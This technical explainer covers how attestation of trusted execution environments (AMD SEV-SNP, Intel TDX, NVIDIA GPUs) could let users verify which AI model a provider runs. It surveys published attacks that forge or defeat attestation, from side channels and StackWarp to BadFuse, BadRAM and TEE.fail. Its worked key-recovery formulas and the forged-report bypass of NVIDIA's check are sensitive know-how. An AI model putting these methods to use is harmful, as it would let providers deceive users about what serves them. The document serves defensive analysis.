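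An attacker in the middle has one connection to the client and another to the TEE, and these give different values of *E*. The value in the TEE's report therefore doesn't match the client's, even if the attacker holds the private key that signs handshakes. Sardar believes this reaches level 3. Formal analysis of the protocol was still under way at the March meeting, where Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that if the client asks for a second report on the same connection, the protocol alone doesn't guarantee that it comes from the same device as the first.

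The connection works before the client has checked the report, so the application has to hold back the prompt until the check is complete.

### TLSLatch

TLSLatch, a system from September 2026, holds back the traffic without any changes to the application or its TLS software. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, tie the report to *Y* = *gʸ*, the one-time value that the server sends in the handshake:

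*b* = Hash(server role, group, *Y*)

Here "group" identifies the mathematical setting in which both sides compute. Each connection goes through three steps:

1. A program inside the TEE watches the handshake. It requests a report containing *b* only if *Y* came from an active connection on its own machine, and it accepts no value of *Y* from outside.
2. A program on the user's computer lets the first handshake message through and holds everything the client sends after it. It computes *b* from the *Y* that the client received and compares the result with the report.
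3. If the report passes, the program releases the traffic and takes no further part in the connection. If the report fails, it drops the traffic.

An attacker that sends its own *Y* cannot get a matching report. If it forwards the TEE's *Y*, the report matches, but the attacker doesn't know *y*, so it cannot compute the keys. Stealing the server certificate's private key doesn't help, because *y* is different for every connection.

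The proof holds against an attacker who has the certificate's private key, but not against one who has copied *y* or compromised an accepted TEE. It also relies on the measured kernel and TLS software to keep *y* inside the TEE. By Sardar and colleagues' standard, the report is not derived from a shared secret, because *Y* is public. They criticise a rival proposal for the same reason, though their seven methods don't include the one described here.

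Gu and colleagues tested TLSLatch on a Hygon processor, a Chinese chip with its own form of TEE, and with clients on Linux, Windows and macOS. For 1 KB requests, TLSLatch took 57–66% less time than a gateway that wraps one encrypted connection inside another. For 64 MB requests, it took 44–82% less time than the method used by Alibaba Cloud's confidential AI service. The tests didn't include AMD or Intel servers.

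### No agreed standard yet

The IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport* charter assigns the SEAT working group to write a standard form of attested TLS. The protocol must allow a fresh report for each connection and leave existing TLS messages and key derivation unchanged. Researchers are meant to analyse it formally while the group writes it.

Progress has been slow. At the March meeting, the chairs said the group would first adopt a document on use cases and then compare the proposed protocols with it. Backers of attestation during the handshake asked the group to adopt their draft, but 19 of the 26 people who answered a poll hadn't read its latest version. Sardar objected that the draft broke the charter by changing how TLS derives its keys.

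*Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026), the group's version of the use cases, appeared in July. Another version of the handshake proposal, *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Reddy, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2026), followed on 5 August. Both this proposal and the one for attestation after the handshake were still individual submissions. A provider that offers attested TLS today has therefore chosen or designed its own method, and a user has to find out which one.

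### Many machines behind one address

A large service spreads its users over many machines, and a *load balancer* picks the machine that will handle each connection. If the balancer forwards the encrypted traffic without decrypting it, the TLS connection ends inside one TEE and the client can check that TEE's report. The next connection may go to a different TEE, so the client has to check another report.

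Some load balancers instead decrypt the connection to decide where to send each request. The client then needs a second layer of encryption, to a key that only the TEE holds, as in Alibaba's service. Apple's Private Cloud Compute likewise encrypts the keys to a request only to the public keys of attested machines. The balancer can choose which of those machines answers, but no other machine can decrypt the request.

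Giving all TEEs the same key would be simpler, since the client could check one report and then use any machine. But the report would show only that one holder of the key runs the right software. The measured software would have to keep the key from reaching any unapproved machine, and a leak from one machine would affect all the others.

A request may also pass through several machines after the first. In WhatsApp's system, the first server checks the others, so a mistake in its check could let the wrong model handle the request without changing the report the app receives.

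### One connection, many answers

A check made when a connection opens applies to everything sent over it. TLSLatch uses its first decision for all later requests, even if the connection stays open all day. A new report during the connection is useful mainly if the software records later changes, such as new weights, in a run-time register.

Attesting each answer with a signature over the prompt and the answer can let a user prove to others what the TEE wrote. A saved TLS conversation can't prove this, because both ends of the connection share the same keys. The TEE can sign every answer with a key whose hash appears in one attestation report, so it doesn't need a new report each time. These signatures also help users who reach a model through a router like OpenRouter, where the user's TLS connection ends at the router.

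TLSLatch has a lower-overhead *batch mode*, in which the two sides record their handshakes and check them together at intervals. Because the client sends prompts before the check, a failed check may come after a prompt has already gone to the wrong machine. This is a serious weakness if the prompt is secret. It may be acceptable to a user who only wants to know which model answered, because they can still discard the answers from that interval.

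## Attacks by the host through software

An attested connection ends inside the measured virtual machine, but the provider still controls the host. The provider can choose when the virtual machine runs, which physical memory it gets and which interrupts reach it. The provider also supplies the motherboard's firmware. AMD and Intel designed their TEEs to withstand abuse of these powers, so a successful software attack, unlike a physical one, breaks one of their guarantees.

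### What the host can learn by watching

A *side channel* is an unintended signal, such as timing, that reveals something about a secret. The host and the virtual machine share a processor, so the host can observe such signals without reading protected data. Asad and colleagues explain that the host can see which memory pages the virtual machine uses and how long each operation takes.

Two techniques make these observations more precise. In *single-stepping*, the host interrupts the virtual machine after every instruction and observes its effects. *Performance counters* are processor registers that count events such as completed instructions. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) cites attacks that extracted cryptographic secrets from these counters and from the processor's power readings. Newer AMD processors can hide the counters from the host, but AMD doesn't promise to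 close every side channel.

Programmers usually defend against timing attacks with *constant-time* code, which takes the same steps and uses the same addresses whatever the secret is. This doesn't help against a side channel in AMD's memory encryption. The chip computes the ciphertext *C* of a block of memory from the virtual machine's key *K*, the physical address *a* and the data *m*:

*C* = Encrypt(*K*, *a*, *m*)

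The same data gives different ciphertexts at two addresses, but writing it to the same address again gives the same ciphertext because the encryption formula has no input that changes over time. Older AMD chips let the host read the ciphertext.

Suppose a signing program copies the bits of a private key one at a time to the same memory location, and the rest of the encrypted block stays the same. The host then sees only two ciphertext values, X and Y. If they appear in the order Y, X, Y, Y, the bits are either 1011 or 0100, and the host can try both. Constant-time code leaks this pattern as easily as any other code.

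AMD's remedy is *ciphertext hiding*, which stops the memory controller from letting the host read a virtual machine's ciphertext. The virtual machine's owner can require this in the launch policy, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. AMD also added a policy setting that prevents the host from relocating pages, because attackers had used relocation to exploit the same side channel. Neither setting stops someone who taps the memory chips, as in the TEE.fail attack.

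### Which leaks threaten integrity

A leak seems to threaten integrity only if the secret is a signing or session key. A host that only reads prompts or weights doesn't change the model's answers, but a stolen key can let it forge a report, relay a genuine one or, with the keys to one connection, change the prompts and answers sent over it.

Most published attacks fit this rule. CipherSteal, which Shen and Qin cite, used ciphertext patterns to recover the inputs of neural networks in TEEs. That would be a serious privacy breach for an AI service, but it wouldn't change the model's output. CipherLeaks used the same side channel to recover keys from constant-time cryptography. If an attacker recovered a server's TLS key this way, a relay would become possible.

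The attestation key's exposure to side channels also depends on where it is held. On AMD machines, a separate security processor holds the key, so spying on the main cores doesn't directly expose it. Intel's quoting enclave runs on the main cores, so its code has to resist side channels itself.

A more accurate version of the rule is that a leak alone doesn't change the answers unless the secret lets its holder impersonate the TEE or control it. For example, an administrator's password is not a signing key, but a host that learns it may be able to log in and replace the software. Side channels can also help an attacker time a different kind of attack. *StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, 2026) used single-stepping and performance counters to find the exact instruction to disturb.

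### The table that protects memory

Encryption stops the host from reading memory but not from rearranging it. SEV-ES, the version of AMD's technology before SEV-SNP, had this weakness. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) gives the example of a program that calls a function to check a login. The host swaps the page containing that function for another page of the same program, where a function always returns the value that means "success". The program then lets the attacker in.

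SEV-SNP prevents this with a *reverse map table*. For each 4 KB page of physical memory, a 16-byte entry records which virtual machine owns the page and the address that virtual machine uses for it. The processor checks the table and blocks any access that conflicts with it. A virtual machine that reads its private memory should therefore get either the data it last wrote or an error.

A server with 4 TB of memory needs a 16 GB table, which is too large to keep inside the processor. The table is stored in ordinary memory instead, where its own entries protect it from the host. According to Schlüter and Shinde, an attacker who can corrupt a single entry can undo all of SEV-SNP's guarantees.

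### CacheWarp, Heckler and WeSee

Some earlier attacks changed a program's execution without touching the table. In CacheWarp, the host made the processor discard recent writes that were still in its cache, so the virtual machine continued with old values. For example, if a discarded write recorded a failed login, the program would continue as if the login had not failed.

AMD fixed CacheWarp on its Zen 3 processors with new *microcode*, the updatable low-level instructions inside a processor. Later generations also have a fix. Michael Schwarz led the team that discovered CacheWarp at CISPA, a German research centre. CISPA reported that the team planned a public testing tool so that it could verify the fix instead of relying on AMD's word.

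Heckler and WeSee abused *interrupts*, which make a processor pause its work and run a special routine. In Heckler, the host sent interrupts that the virtual machine didn't expect, and the routines they triggered changed values in the machine's registers. In WeSee, the host gave a false reason for a signal that SEV-SNP uses for communication between the host and the virtual machine. The virtual machine's routine then copied data for the attacker, who could use this to inject code.

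Zhang and colleagues report that Heckler and WeSee no longer work on updated systems. AMD offers several ways to restrict interrupts. On its newest processors, the virtual machine can list the interrupts it accepts, and the hardware blocks the rest.

All three attacks leave the launch measurement correct, as BadAML does, so even a fresh attestation report wouldn't reveal them.

### False measurements from a genuine chip

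The reverse map table can't protect itself until it exists, so other barriers have to keep the main cores out while the security processor writes the first version. Schlüter and Shinde found that these barriers don't stop data that a core wrote earlier and still holds in its cache. This data can reach memory after the barriers are up and overwrite part of the new table. The attack, RMPocalypse, worked on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors.

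*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) corrupted the same table in a different way. Modern AMD processors consist of several chips joined by a network called Infinity Fabric. The motherboard's firmware sets some of the network's routing rules and should then have them locked, but AMD's security processor didn't check that they were locked. A malicious host could leave the rules unlocked and divert the security processor's writes to the table, so the table kept whatever the host had put there.

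Control of the table gives the host access to a page in which the security processor keeps a virtual machine's measurement and settings. The security processor encrypts this page but relies on the table to prevent changes to it. This has two consequences for attestation:

- *False measurement.* The host runs the approved virtual machine once and saves its encrypted measurement. It then starts an altered virtual machine and replaces the real measurement with the saved one. A genuine chip signs a report that contains the expected hash, although different software is running. This worked in every Fabricked test.
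- *Hidden debugging.* The host waits until the client has accepted the report, then turns on debug mode, which lets it read and change the virtual machine's memory. The host cannot choose what its altered ciphertext will decrypt to, so each attempt has a 50% chance. After ten attempts, the chance of success is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%. Fabricked needed 1.97 attempts and 1.6 milliseconds on average.

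A false measurement is worse for the client than a later change, because the report is wrong from the start and still passes all six checks. Attested TLS doesn't help, because the altered virtual machine generates the connection's key and puts it in the report. The altered software could also load any model and accept an unprotected GPU.

Neither attack changes the security processor's own firmware, so the version number in the report should still be accurate. A client can protect itself by rejecting versions that lack the fix. For Fabricked, AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) lists the minimum version for each generation of server processor. Its summary mentions only some Zen 5 products, but its list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 servers. Schlüter and colleagues tested only Zen 5 because they lacked suitable motherboards for the older generations.

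Other attacks resemble Fabricked. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* describes a new class of vulnerabilities that arise because designers built these internal networks for performance. In *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026), the host changes the addresses of internal devices to trick the security processor into writing values that the attacker controls. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another flaw in how the security processor accesses memory, though exploiting it would require precise timing. A client should probably expect to raise its minimum version again.

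### StackWarp: moving the stack pointer

A running program keeps temporary values and the addresses its functions should return to in an area of memory called the *stack*. A register called the stack pointer marks the current position in the stack. If the pointer moves unexpectedly, the program reads the wrong value or returns to the wrong place.

AMD's cores can each run two threads at once, so the host may be using one half of a core while the virtual machine uses the other. Zhang and colleagues found an undocumented setting, shared by both halves, that let the host shift the virtual machine's stack pointer by a chosen distance. They used it to log in through OpenSSH without the password in seven of ten attempts, gain administrator rights in 16 of 20 attempts, and take control of the kernel in all ten attempts.

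In a fourth test they recovered an RSA signing key. An RSA signature on a message *x* is *S* = *xᵈ* mod *N*, where *d* is the private key and *N* = *pq* is the product of two secret primes. To save time, programs often compute the signature separately modulo *p* and modulo *q*, then combine the results. Suppose the attack corrupts only the part modulo *p*. The faulty signature *S′* still agrees with *S* modulo *q*, so *q* divides their difference but *p* does not, and the greatest common divisor reveals *q*:

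gcd(*S* − *S′*, *N*) = *q*

For example, if *N* = 77, *S* = 30 and *S′* = 52, the difference is −22. The greatest common divisor of 22 and 77 is 11, so the primes are 11 and 7. In 49 of 100 trials on a real 2,048-bit key, the attack produced a faulty signature that revealed the key.

A brief disturbance can therefore expose a key that remains useful for months. If the key belongs to a TLS server, the host could use it for a relay even after AMD's fix is installed. Services that may have been vulnerable should replace such keys when they update.

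AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* gives StackWarp a severity score of 3.2 out of 10, or 4.6 on a newer scale. These scores are low partly because the attacker must already be an administrator of the machine. They are a poor guide to how much the flaw matters to a client who doesn't trust the provider, because the administrator is the attacker that client worries about.

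AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode. A client can also refuse machines that run two threads per core, because the attestation report shows whether this feature is on. AMD has defined another option that keeps the core's other thread idle while the virtual machine runs, but Zhang and colleagues couldn't test it because the standard Linux hypervisor didn't support it yet.

### What is known about Intel TDX

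A host has similar powers over an Intel TDX virtual machine. It schedules the work, manages the memory and controls the motherboard's firmware. There is limited evidence on whether the 2026 attacks also work against TDX.

Zhang and colleagues repeated their search for dangerous settings on an Intel Xeon Gold 6526Y. Some settings crashed the system, which a host can do anyway, but none changed the execution of the TDX virtual machine. This is good evidence that the processor has no direct counterpart to StackWarp, but weak evidence that it lacks other kinds of flaws, because the search covered only settings that one half of a core can use to affect the other.

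Schlüter and colleagues couldn't test Fabricked on TDX. Intel checks how the firmware has configured the machine using signed modules and microcode that run on the main cores, rather than a separate security processor. It also supplies signed, platform-specific software for different motherboards. AMD gives motherboard makers more freedom to set the routing rules and checks the result afterwards. Intel's approach leaves less for motherboard makers to misconfigure, but its checks are proprietary and undocumented, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the checks have a similar gap. An earlier review by Google's Project Zero considered malicious motherboard firmware and found no weakness in TDX.

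If someone did find a way to disturb a running TDX virtual machine, its run-time registers probably wouldn't show it, because the software would not record a shifted stack pointer or an old value in memory. The client would again depend on a fix and on the version numbers in the report.

AMD's longer list of known attacks doesn't prove that its chips are less secure. AMD published part of its security firmware in 2023, and Fabricked relied on AMD's documentation and code for its analysis of the system. Intel's closed design makes such analysis harder for both attackers and independent researchers.

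### A different signing key for each firmware version

Rejecting old firmware works only if old firmware cannot be used to produce reports that name a newer version. AMD's first TEEs signed every report with one fixed key, so an attacker could install an old version with a known flaw, steal the key, and forge reports that named any version. SEV-SNP instead gives each version its own attestation key, which AMD calls the Versioned Chip Endorsement Key.

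Every chip contains a 256-bit secret, the *root seed*, stored in fuses that the manufacturer burns permanently. Versions run from 0 to 255. Code built into the chip starts with the root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

*s*₂₅₅ = root seed

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = Hash(*s*ᵥ)

The seed for version *v* is therefore the root seed hashed 255 − *v* times. The built-in code then erases the seeds of newer versions and blocks access to the root seed before it starts any firmware.

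Suppose version 5 has a flaw that AMD fixed in version 20:

| Firmware version | Hashes applied to the root seed |
|---|---|
| 255 | 0 |
| 20 | 235 |
| 5 | 250 |
| 0 | 255 |

Anyone who knows *s*₂₀ can hash it 15 times to get *s*₅. An attacker who breaks into version 5 and learns *s*₅ would have to reverse 15 hashes to get *s*₂₀, and there is no known practical way to reverse even one. The attacker can forge reports for version 5 and older, but a client that requires version 20 will reject them.

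AMD deliberately lets newer firmware compute the keys of older versions, because after an update a machine may have to keep signing with the old key until AMD's certificate for the new key is available.

The real scheme applies this chain in three layers, for the bootloader (the first firmware to load), the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode. An extra hash separates each layer from the next, so the final key depends on all three version numbers. The scheme is secure only if nobody learns the root seed.

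### MilanLaunchy and BadFuse

In May 2026, a software attack that extracts the root seed became public. Shen and Qin carried it out on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs only full control of the host's software and the ability to replace the firmware stored on the motherboard, both of which the SEV-SNP threat model assumes a malicious host has. Other researchers had earlier extracted the same kind of secret by disturbing the chip's voltage, which requires physical access.

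The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, uses a flaw that AMD disclosed in 2021. Milan's built-in code checks AMD's signature on encrypted firmware but not the decrypted result, so an attacker who can change the decryption key can change what runs. The secret that protects this decryption is the same in every Milan processor, so an attacker only has to learn it from one machine. They can then run their own code on the security processor.

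In 2021, AMD responded by ending its distribution of encrypted firmware and raising the bootloader's version number. It couldn't change the code built into the chip, and Milan doesn't prevent anyone from reinstalling an old bootloader, so MilanLaunchy still works on a machine that its owner has downgraded. But the chip gives the old bootloader only the seed for the lowest version number, and the hash chain prevents it from deriving the seeds for newer versions. MilanLaunchy by itself therefore doesn't work against a client that requires newer firmware.

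BadFuse defeats the hash chain. Milan prevents firmware from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them or to other security fuses. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit this:

- The attacker can make the chip accept a signing key of their own in place of AMD's. They can then run firmware that declares itself version 255, and the seed for version 255 is the root seed.
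- The attacker can change the fuses of the root seed and observe whether the attestation key changes. This reveals the secret bit by bit without reading it directly.

With the root seed, the machine's owner can compute the attestation key for any version, including versions that AMD hasn't released. The owner can then sign a report with any measurement, settings and nonce, which violates the assumption that only genuine chips hold attestation keys.

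Each chip has its own root seed, so extracting one doesn't expose the others. But a client that accepts reports from any Milan processor can be deceived by any owner who has extracted a seed. A provider could extract the seed from one Milan server and use it to sign reports for a service that runs entirely on ordinary machines.

### AMD's response

Shen and Qin reported MilanLaunchy in January 2026 and BadFuse in April. Three weeks after the second report, AMD replied that no action was necessary, because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, which depends on a vulnerability that was already public. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026), published on 12 May, calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that the company had dealt with in 2021, and doesn't mention BadFuse.

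AMD's notice says that MilanLaunchy is impossible on firmware version MilanPI 1.0.0.3 or later. CIRCL's *cve-2021-26315* (2021), a public record of the original flaw, lists 1.0.0.4 as the first fixed version. The difference hardly matters here, because the machine's owner chooses which firmware to install.

AMD's answer makes sense for an owner who wants to keep outsiders from running code on the security processor, but it doesn't protect a client from the owner. A dishonest owner can install the old firmware, extract the root seed once, and use it to forge reports that name the latest version. Asad and colleagues describe the initial weakness as patched, which is true of current firmware but, like AMD's answer, wrongly suggests that clients are safe from this attack.

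Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy, so an attacker would first need another way to run code on their security processors. Shen and Qin ran their experiments only on Milan, and their results don't show whether later chips protect their fuses from writing.

For future processors, Shen and Qin recommend write-protecting the fuses and enforcing error checks that AMD designed but left switched off. AMD could also make each key depend on the firmware's contents as well as its version number. Malicious firmware would then get the wrong key, and newer firmware could not sign with older versions' keys. None of these changes helps the Milan processors already in use, so a cautious client should reject reports from that generation.

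### From attack to remedy

A flaw in how AMD processors verify microcode also allowed a host to load malicious microcode. AMD released new microcode and, for some machines, new SEV firmware that lets a client confirm the fix through attestation.

| Attack | Premise that fails | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Side channels that reveal a key | Only genuine chips hold attestation keys, or the request reaches the measured machine | Constant-time code, ciphertext hiding, new keys after a leak |
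| CacheWarp | The chip prevents changes after launch | New microcode on Zen 3, or a later processor |
| Heckler and WeSee | The chip prevents changes after launch | Restrictions on interrupts |
| Malicious microcode | The chip measures correctly and prevents later changes | New microcode, confirmed through the report |
| RMPocalypse and Fabricked | The chip measures correctly and prevents later changes | Minimum firmware version |
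| StackWarp | The chip prevents changes after launch | Minimum microcode version, or one thread per core |
| MilanLaunchy alone | Only genuine chips hold attestation keys, but only for old firmware | Minimum firmware version |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse | Only genuine chips hold attestation keys | Reject Milan processors |

### How long a client stays exposed

A provider's update protects a client only if the provider is honest. A dishonest provider can leave one machine unpatched and use it for the attack, so the client has to reject old versions itself.

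An AMD report contains several version numbers: the firmware version now running, the version the signing key belongs to, the version at launch, and the oldest version the machine may roll back to. The client should apply its minimum to the signing key's version, as WhatsApp's app now does, because the hash chain and AMD's certificate support that number.

Newer reports also list which individual fixes were active at launch and which are active now. Two machines with the same firmware version can differ in whether a fix is on. For Fabricked, AMD tells clients of Milan machines to require SEV firmware version 29 and to check for one of these fixes.

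The dates below show how long the process takes:

| Flaw | Researchers told AMD | AMD released fixes | Flaw became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious microcode | 25 September 2024 | 17 December 2024 | 3 February 2025 |
| RMPocalypse | 3 February 2025 | By 30 June 2025 for Zen 5 | October 2025 |
| StackWarp | 24 March 2025 | From 30 June 2025 | 15 January 2026 |
| Fabricked | August 2025 | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 14 April 2026 |

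The dates for malicious microcode come from Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen* (2025). For RMPocalypse, GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists the first safe firmware package for Zen 5. That package also fixes StackWarp, so AMD's StackWarp notice gives its release date.

AMD released its fixes about seven weeks to six months before the public announcements. This gives providers time to update, but clients don't yet know which versions to reject. For StackWarp, AMD added the minimum values for attestation to its notice on 27 February 2026, six weeks after the announcement. A client that waited for those values accepted vulnerable machines for eleven months after AMD learned of the flaw, and a client that never raises its minimum will keep accepting them.

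A released fix also takes time to reach the machines. AMD sends firmware packages to manufacturers, which turn them into updates for particular motherboards. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, a server maker's notice about RMPocalypse, lists the updates for each processor generation. The provider then has to install the update and usually restart the server. Some microcode, including AMD's StackWarp fix, can load without a restart.

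If a client raises its minimum on the day of an announcement, it may lock out honest providers that haven't finished updating. Allowing a few weeks' grace gives dishonest providers that time to attack with a published method. A short outage seems the smaller risk for a service that handles valuable secrets.

*Revocation* deals with keys that a version check cannot catch. AMD publishes a list of certificates that clients should no longer accept, and can add the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked. But AMD has to know about the leak, and an owner who secretly extracts a root seed has no reason to report it. AMD could instead revoke the certificate that covers the whole Milan generation, but every honest Milan customer would then lose attestation too. AMD's reply to Shen and Qin gives no sign that it plans to do this.

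## Attacks by someone who can touch the machine

Software alone can extract a root seed from a Milan processor. An owner who opens the server can take keys from much newer machines, even fully updated ones. Intel and AMD don't treat this as a flaw because both exclude such physical attacks from their TEEs' threat models. But the cloud provider, which the TEE is supposed to check, has this kind of access.

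An attestation report doesn't show who has physical access to the machine. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, which runs TEE services for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that a server in a garage can produce the same kind of report as one in a large data centre. This mattered less when vendors could assume that their customers trusted whoever housed the machine. Rezabek (2026) writes that turning TEEs into a cloud-only technology "conveniently" ruled out attackers with physical access.

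### Two addresses for the same memory

Server memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, and the processor reads each module's size from a small chip on the module. In BadRAM, an attack from 2024, the attacker rewrites the data on one of these chips to overstate the module's size.

Suppose a 32 GB memory module reports a capacity of 64 GB. The processor then uses one more address bit than the module has, and the module ignores it. Addresses 5 GB and 37 GB now lead to the same cells, which makes them *aliases*. If the processor has assigned the cells at 5 GB to a confidential virtual machine, it blocks the host from that address, but the host can still reach them through 37 GB.

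Kowatek's *AMD’s trusted execution environment blown wide open by new BadRAM attack* explains how this defeats attestation. The attacker copies the hash of an approved virtual machine from protected memory, starts a backdoored one, and overwrites its hash with the copy. The chip then signs a report with the expected measurement, as in Fabricked. *BadRAM* (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025) reports that the equipment costs about $10 and that the attacker needs to handle the module only once. Intel's TDX and the server version of SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects a single program, already checked for aliases at start-up. AMD has since added such a check to SEV-SNP.

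A start-up check doesn't catch aliases that appear later. For an attack called Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an *interposer*, a small circuit that sits between the processor and a memory module. The interposer passes every address through unchanged while the machine starts. The researchers explain in The Hacker News (2025) that they then flip a switch, and it starts redirecting protected addresses to places they control. They can then corrupt encrypted memory or restore old contents.

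The interposer costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven. According to the researchers' conference abstract, reproduced by cysecstream (2026), the attack extracts an SGX key used in attestation and bypasses attestation on updated SEV-SNP machines. No software or firmware update can fix the problem, SecurityWeek reports, and the researchers have published everything needed to build the interposer.

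### Reading a key from encrypted traffic

An interposer that only observes memory traffic can also do damage. Intel's memory encryption, like AMD's, produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address, and an observer can learn to recognise these repeats. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue used this weakness in WireTap to attack SGX on Intel processors with DDR4 memory, then extended the method to the newer DDR5.

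Chuang, Seto and colleagues report in *TEE.fail* (IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2026) that their equipment cost under $1,000, whereas a comparable set-up in earlier work cost about $170,000. They bought old signal-recording equipment and built the interposer with tweezers and a soldering iron. Their equipment could watch only one of the machine's sixteen or more memory channels, so they changed the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, says the attack takes three minutes. He notes that the attacker must also compromise the operating system's kernel, but a cloud provider already controls the host's kernel.

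The attack exploits how programs compute digital signatures with ECDSA, a common method that picks a secret random number *k* for each signature. To save time, the program often prepares a table of intermediate results and looks up one entry for every few bits of *k*. With 4 bits at a time, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 lookups. The attacker records the ciphertext of each entry while the program fills the table. When the program later reads an entry, the attacker matches its ciphertext to the recorded ones and learns the corresponding bits of *k*.

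One such *k* is enough to reveal the private key. An ECDSA signature is a pair of numbers (*r*, *s*) for a message with hash *h*, with

*s* = *k*⁻¹(*h* + *rd*) mod *n*

where *d* is the private key and *n* is a public constant. Someone who knows *k* can rearrange this:

*d* = (*sk* − *h*)*r*⁻¹ mod *n*

For example, take the made-up values *n* = 11, *r* = 5, *h* = 4, *s* = 2 and *k* = 3. Then *sk* − *h* = 2, the inverse of 5 modulo 11 is 9, and *d* = 18 mod 11 = 7.

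On Intel machines, the researchers used this method to extract a *provisioning key*. Intel certifies one for each platform, and a second Intel enclave uses it to certify the quoting enclave's attestation key. The machine they attacked had the status "UpToDate", meaning Intel considered it fully patched. They used the stolen key to certify an attestation key of their own, and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. Rejecting old versions doesn't stop this attack, since the stolen key belongs to a current version.

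The result for AMD was less severe because the researchers didn't extract its attestation key, which the separate security processor holds. They did extract signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 processor. This worked even with ciphertext hiding on, because that feature doesn't cover the memory wires. A stolen TLS key would allow a relay, while the provisioning key from an Intel machine lets its holder forge the attestation report.

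| Attack | Device | Cost | Memory | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | Altered memory module | About $10 | DDR4 and DDR5 | SEV-SNP attestation, until AMD's fix |
| Battering RAM | Interposer that redirects addresses | About $50 | DDR4 | SGX keys, SEV-SNP attestation |
| WireTap | Interposer that listens | Up to $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Interposer that listens | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | SGX and TDX attestation, keys inside SEV-SNP virtual machines |

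### Passing NVIDIA's check without a TEE

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged reports on dstack, the framework that Phala and NEAR AI build on. One of their test applications, a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation check while running with no TEE protection.

They needed two reports to do this. They forged the CPU's report with the stolen Intel key. For the GPU, they presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as their own, so they didn't have to break NVIDIA's hardware or steal an NVIDIA key.

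This works because the GPU's report doesn't identify the model, and the measured software has to check that the GPU is in the same machine. If the CPU's report is forged, that software may not be running anywhere. The GPU's report then proves that a protected GPU exists, but the user's prompt goes to a machine that doesn't use it.

Of all the attacks on TEEs, this one most resembles a provider secretly serving another model. The person running the machine could load a quantised model, or a different one, without changing either report. As with BadFuse, the forger chooses the nonce and public key in the report, so attested TLS wouldn't help. A newer GPU with encrypted NVLink wouldn't help either, because the prompt never has to reach the GPU that signed the report.

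The researchers also showed that reading one machine's own encryption key from memory could expose all of Secret Network, a blockchain for confidential programs. The network's validating machines all share one master key, which the researchers could obtain using that encryption key, without needing the provisioning key. TEEs behind one web address also sometimes share a secret.

### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

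AMD doesn't plan to release a fix for either kind of interposer. It says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that such attacks are outside the published threat model. Intel (2025) took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM and declined to issue a vulnerability entry, citing a 2021 paper in which it had described the limits of its memory encryption. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

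There is a reasonable case for this. An intruder in a large data centre has to get past guards, cameras and locked doors, find the right server, take it out of service and open it. A technician may be allowed to open the server but still needs control of the host's operating system, which a careful operator gives to someone else. Tampering with thousands of servers unnoticed would be close to impossible. A customer under contract with a large cloud company can also sue.

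*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) argues that a provider caught attacking its own servers would lose far more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain.

These obstacles work well against a rogue technician but much less well against the provider, which directs the guards, decides who may open a server, and already runs the host's software. The provider could also carry out the attack on a server that has never been in the data centre.

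The economic argument proves less than it seems to, because the same fear for its reputation should also stop a provider from swapping the model. A user who finds that convincing has little need of a TEE. But a TEE does make the swap harder to carry out and to excuse. On an ordinary server, replacing a model takes a change of settings, which one manager can order and later call a mistake. With a TEE, the provider would have to extract a key and run a service that forges reports, which takes planning and specialists and could not be explained as an accident. Most providers that cut corners to save money would probably not go that far.

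Intel leaves the judgement to the customer, advising anyone who relies on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected.

### One key for a whole fleet

With Intel's TEEs, the provider has to open only one server, and it can remove the interposer as soon as it has the provisioning key. The difficulty of opening thousands of servers unnoticed therefore does not prevent the attack.

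A single tampered AMD server could probably supply false attestation reports for a whole fleet too, even though its attestation key stays inside the chip. After a Battering RAM attack, an altered virtual machine on that server could request any number of reports showing the approved measurement. Software chooses the contents of each report's REPORT_DATA field, so the virtual machine could insert the keys of ordinary machines elsewhere. But the tampered server has to keep running, so an inspection might find it.

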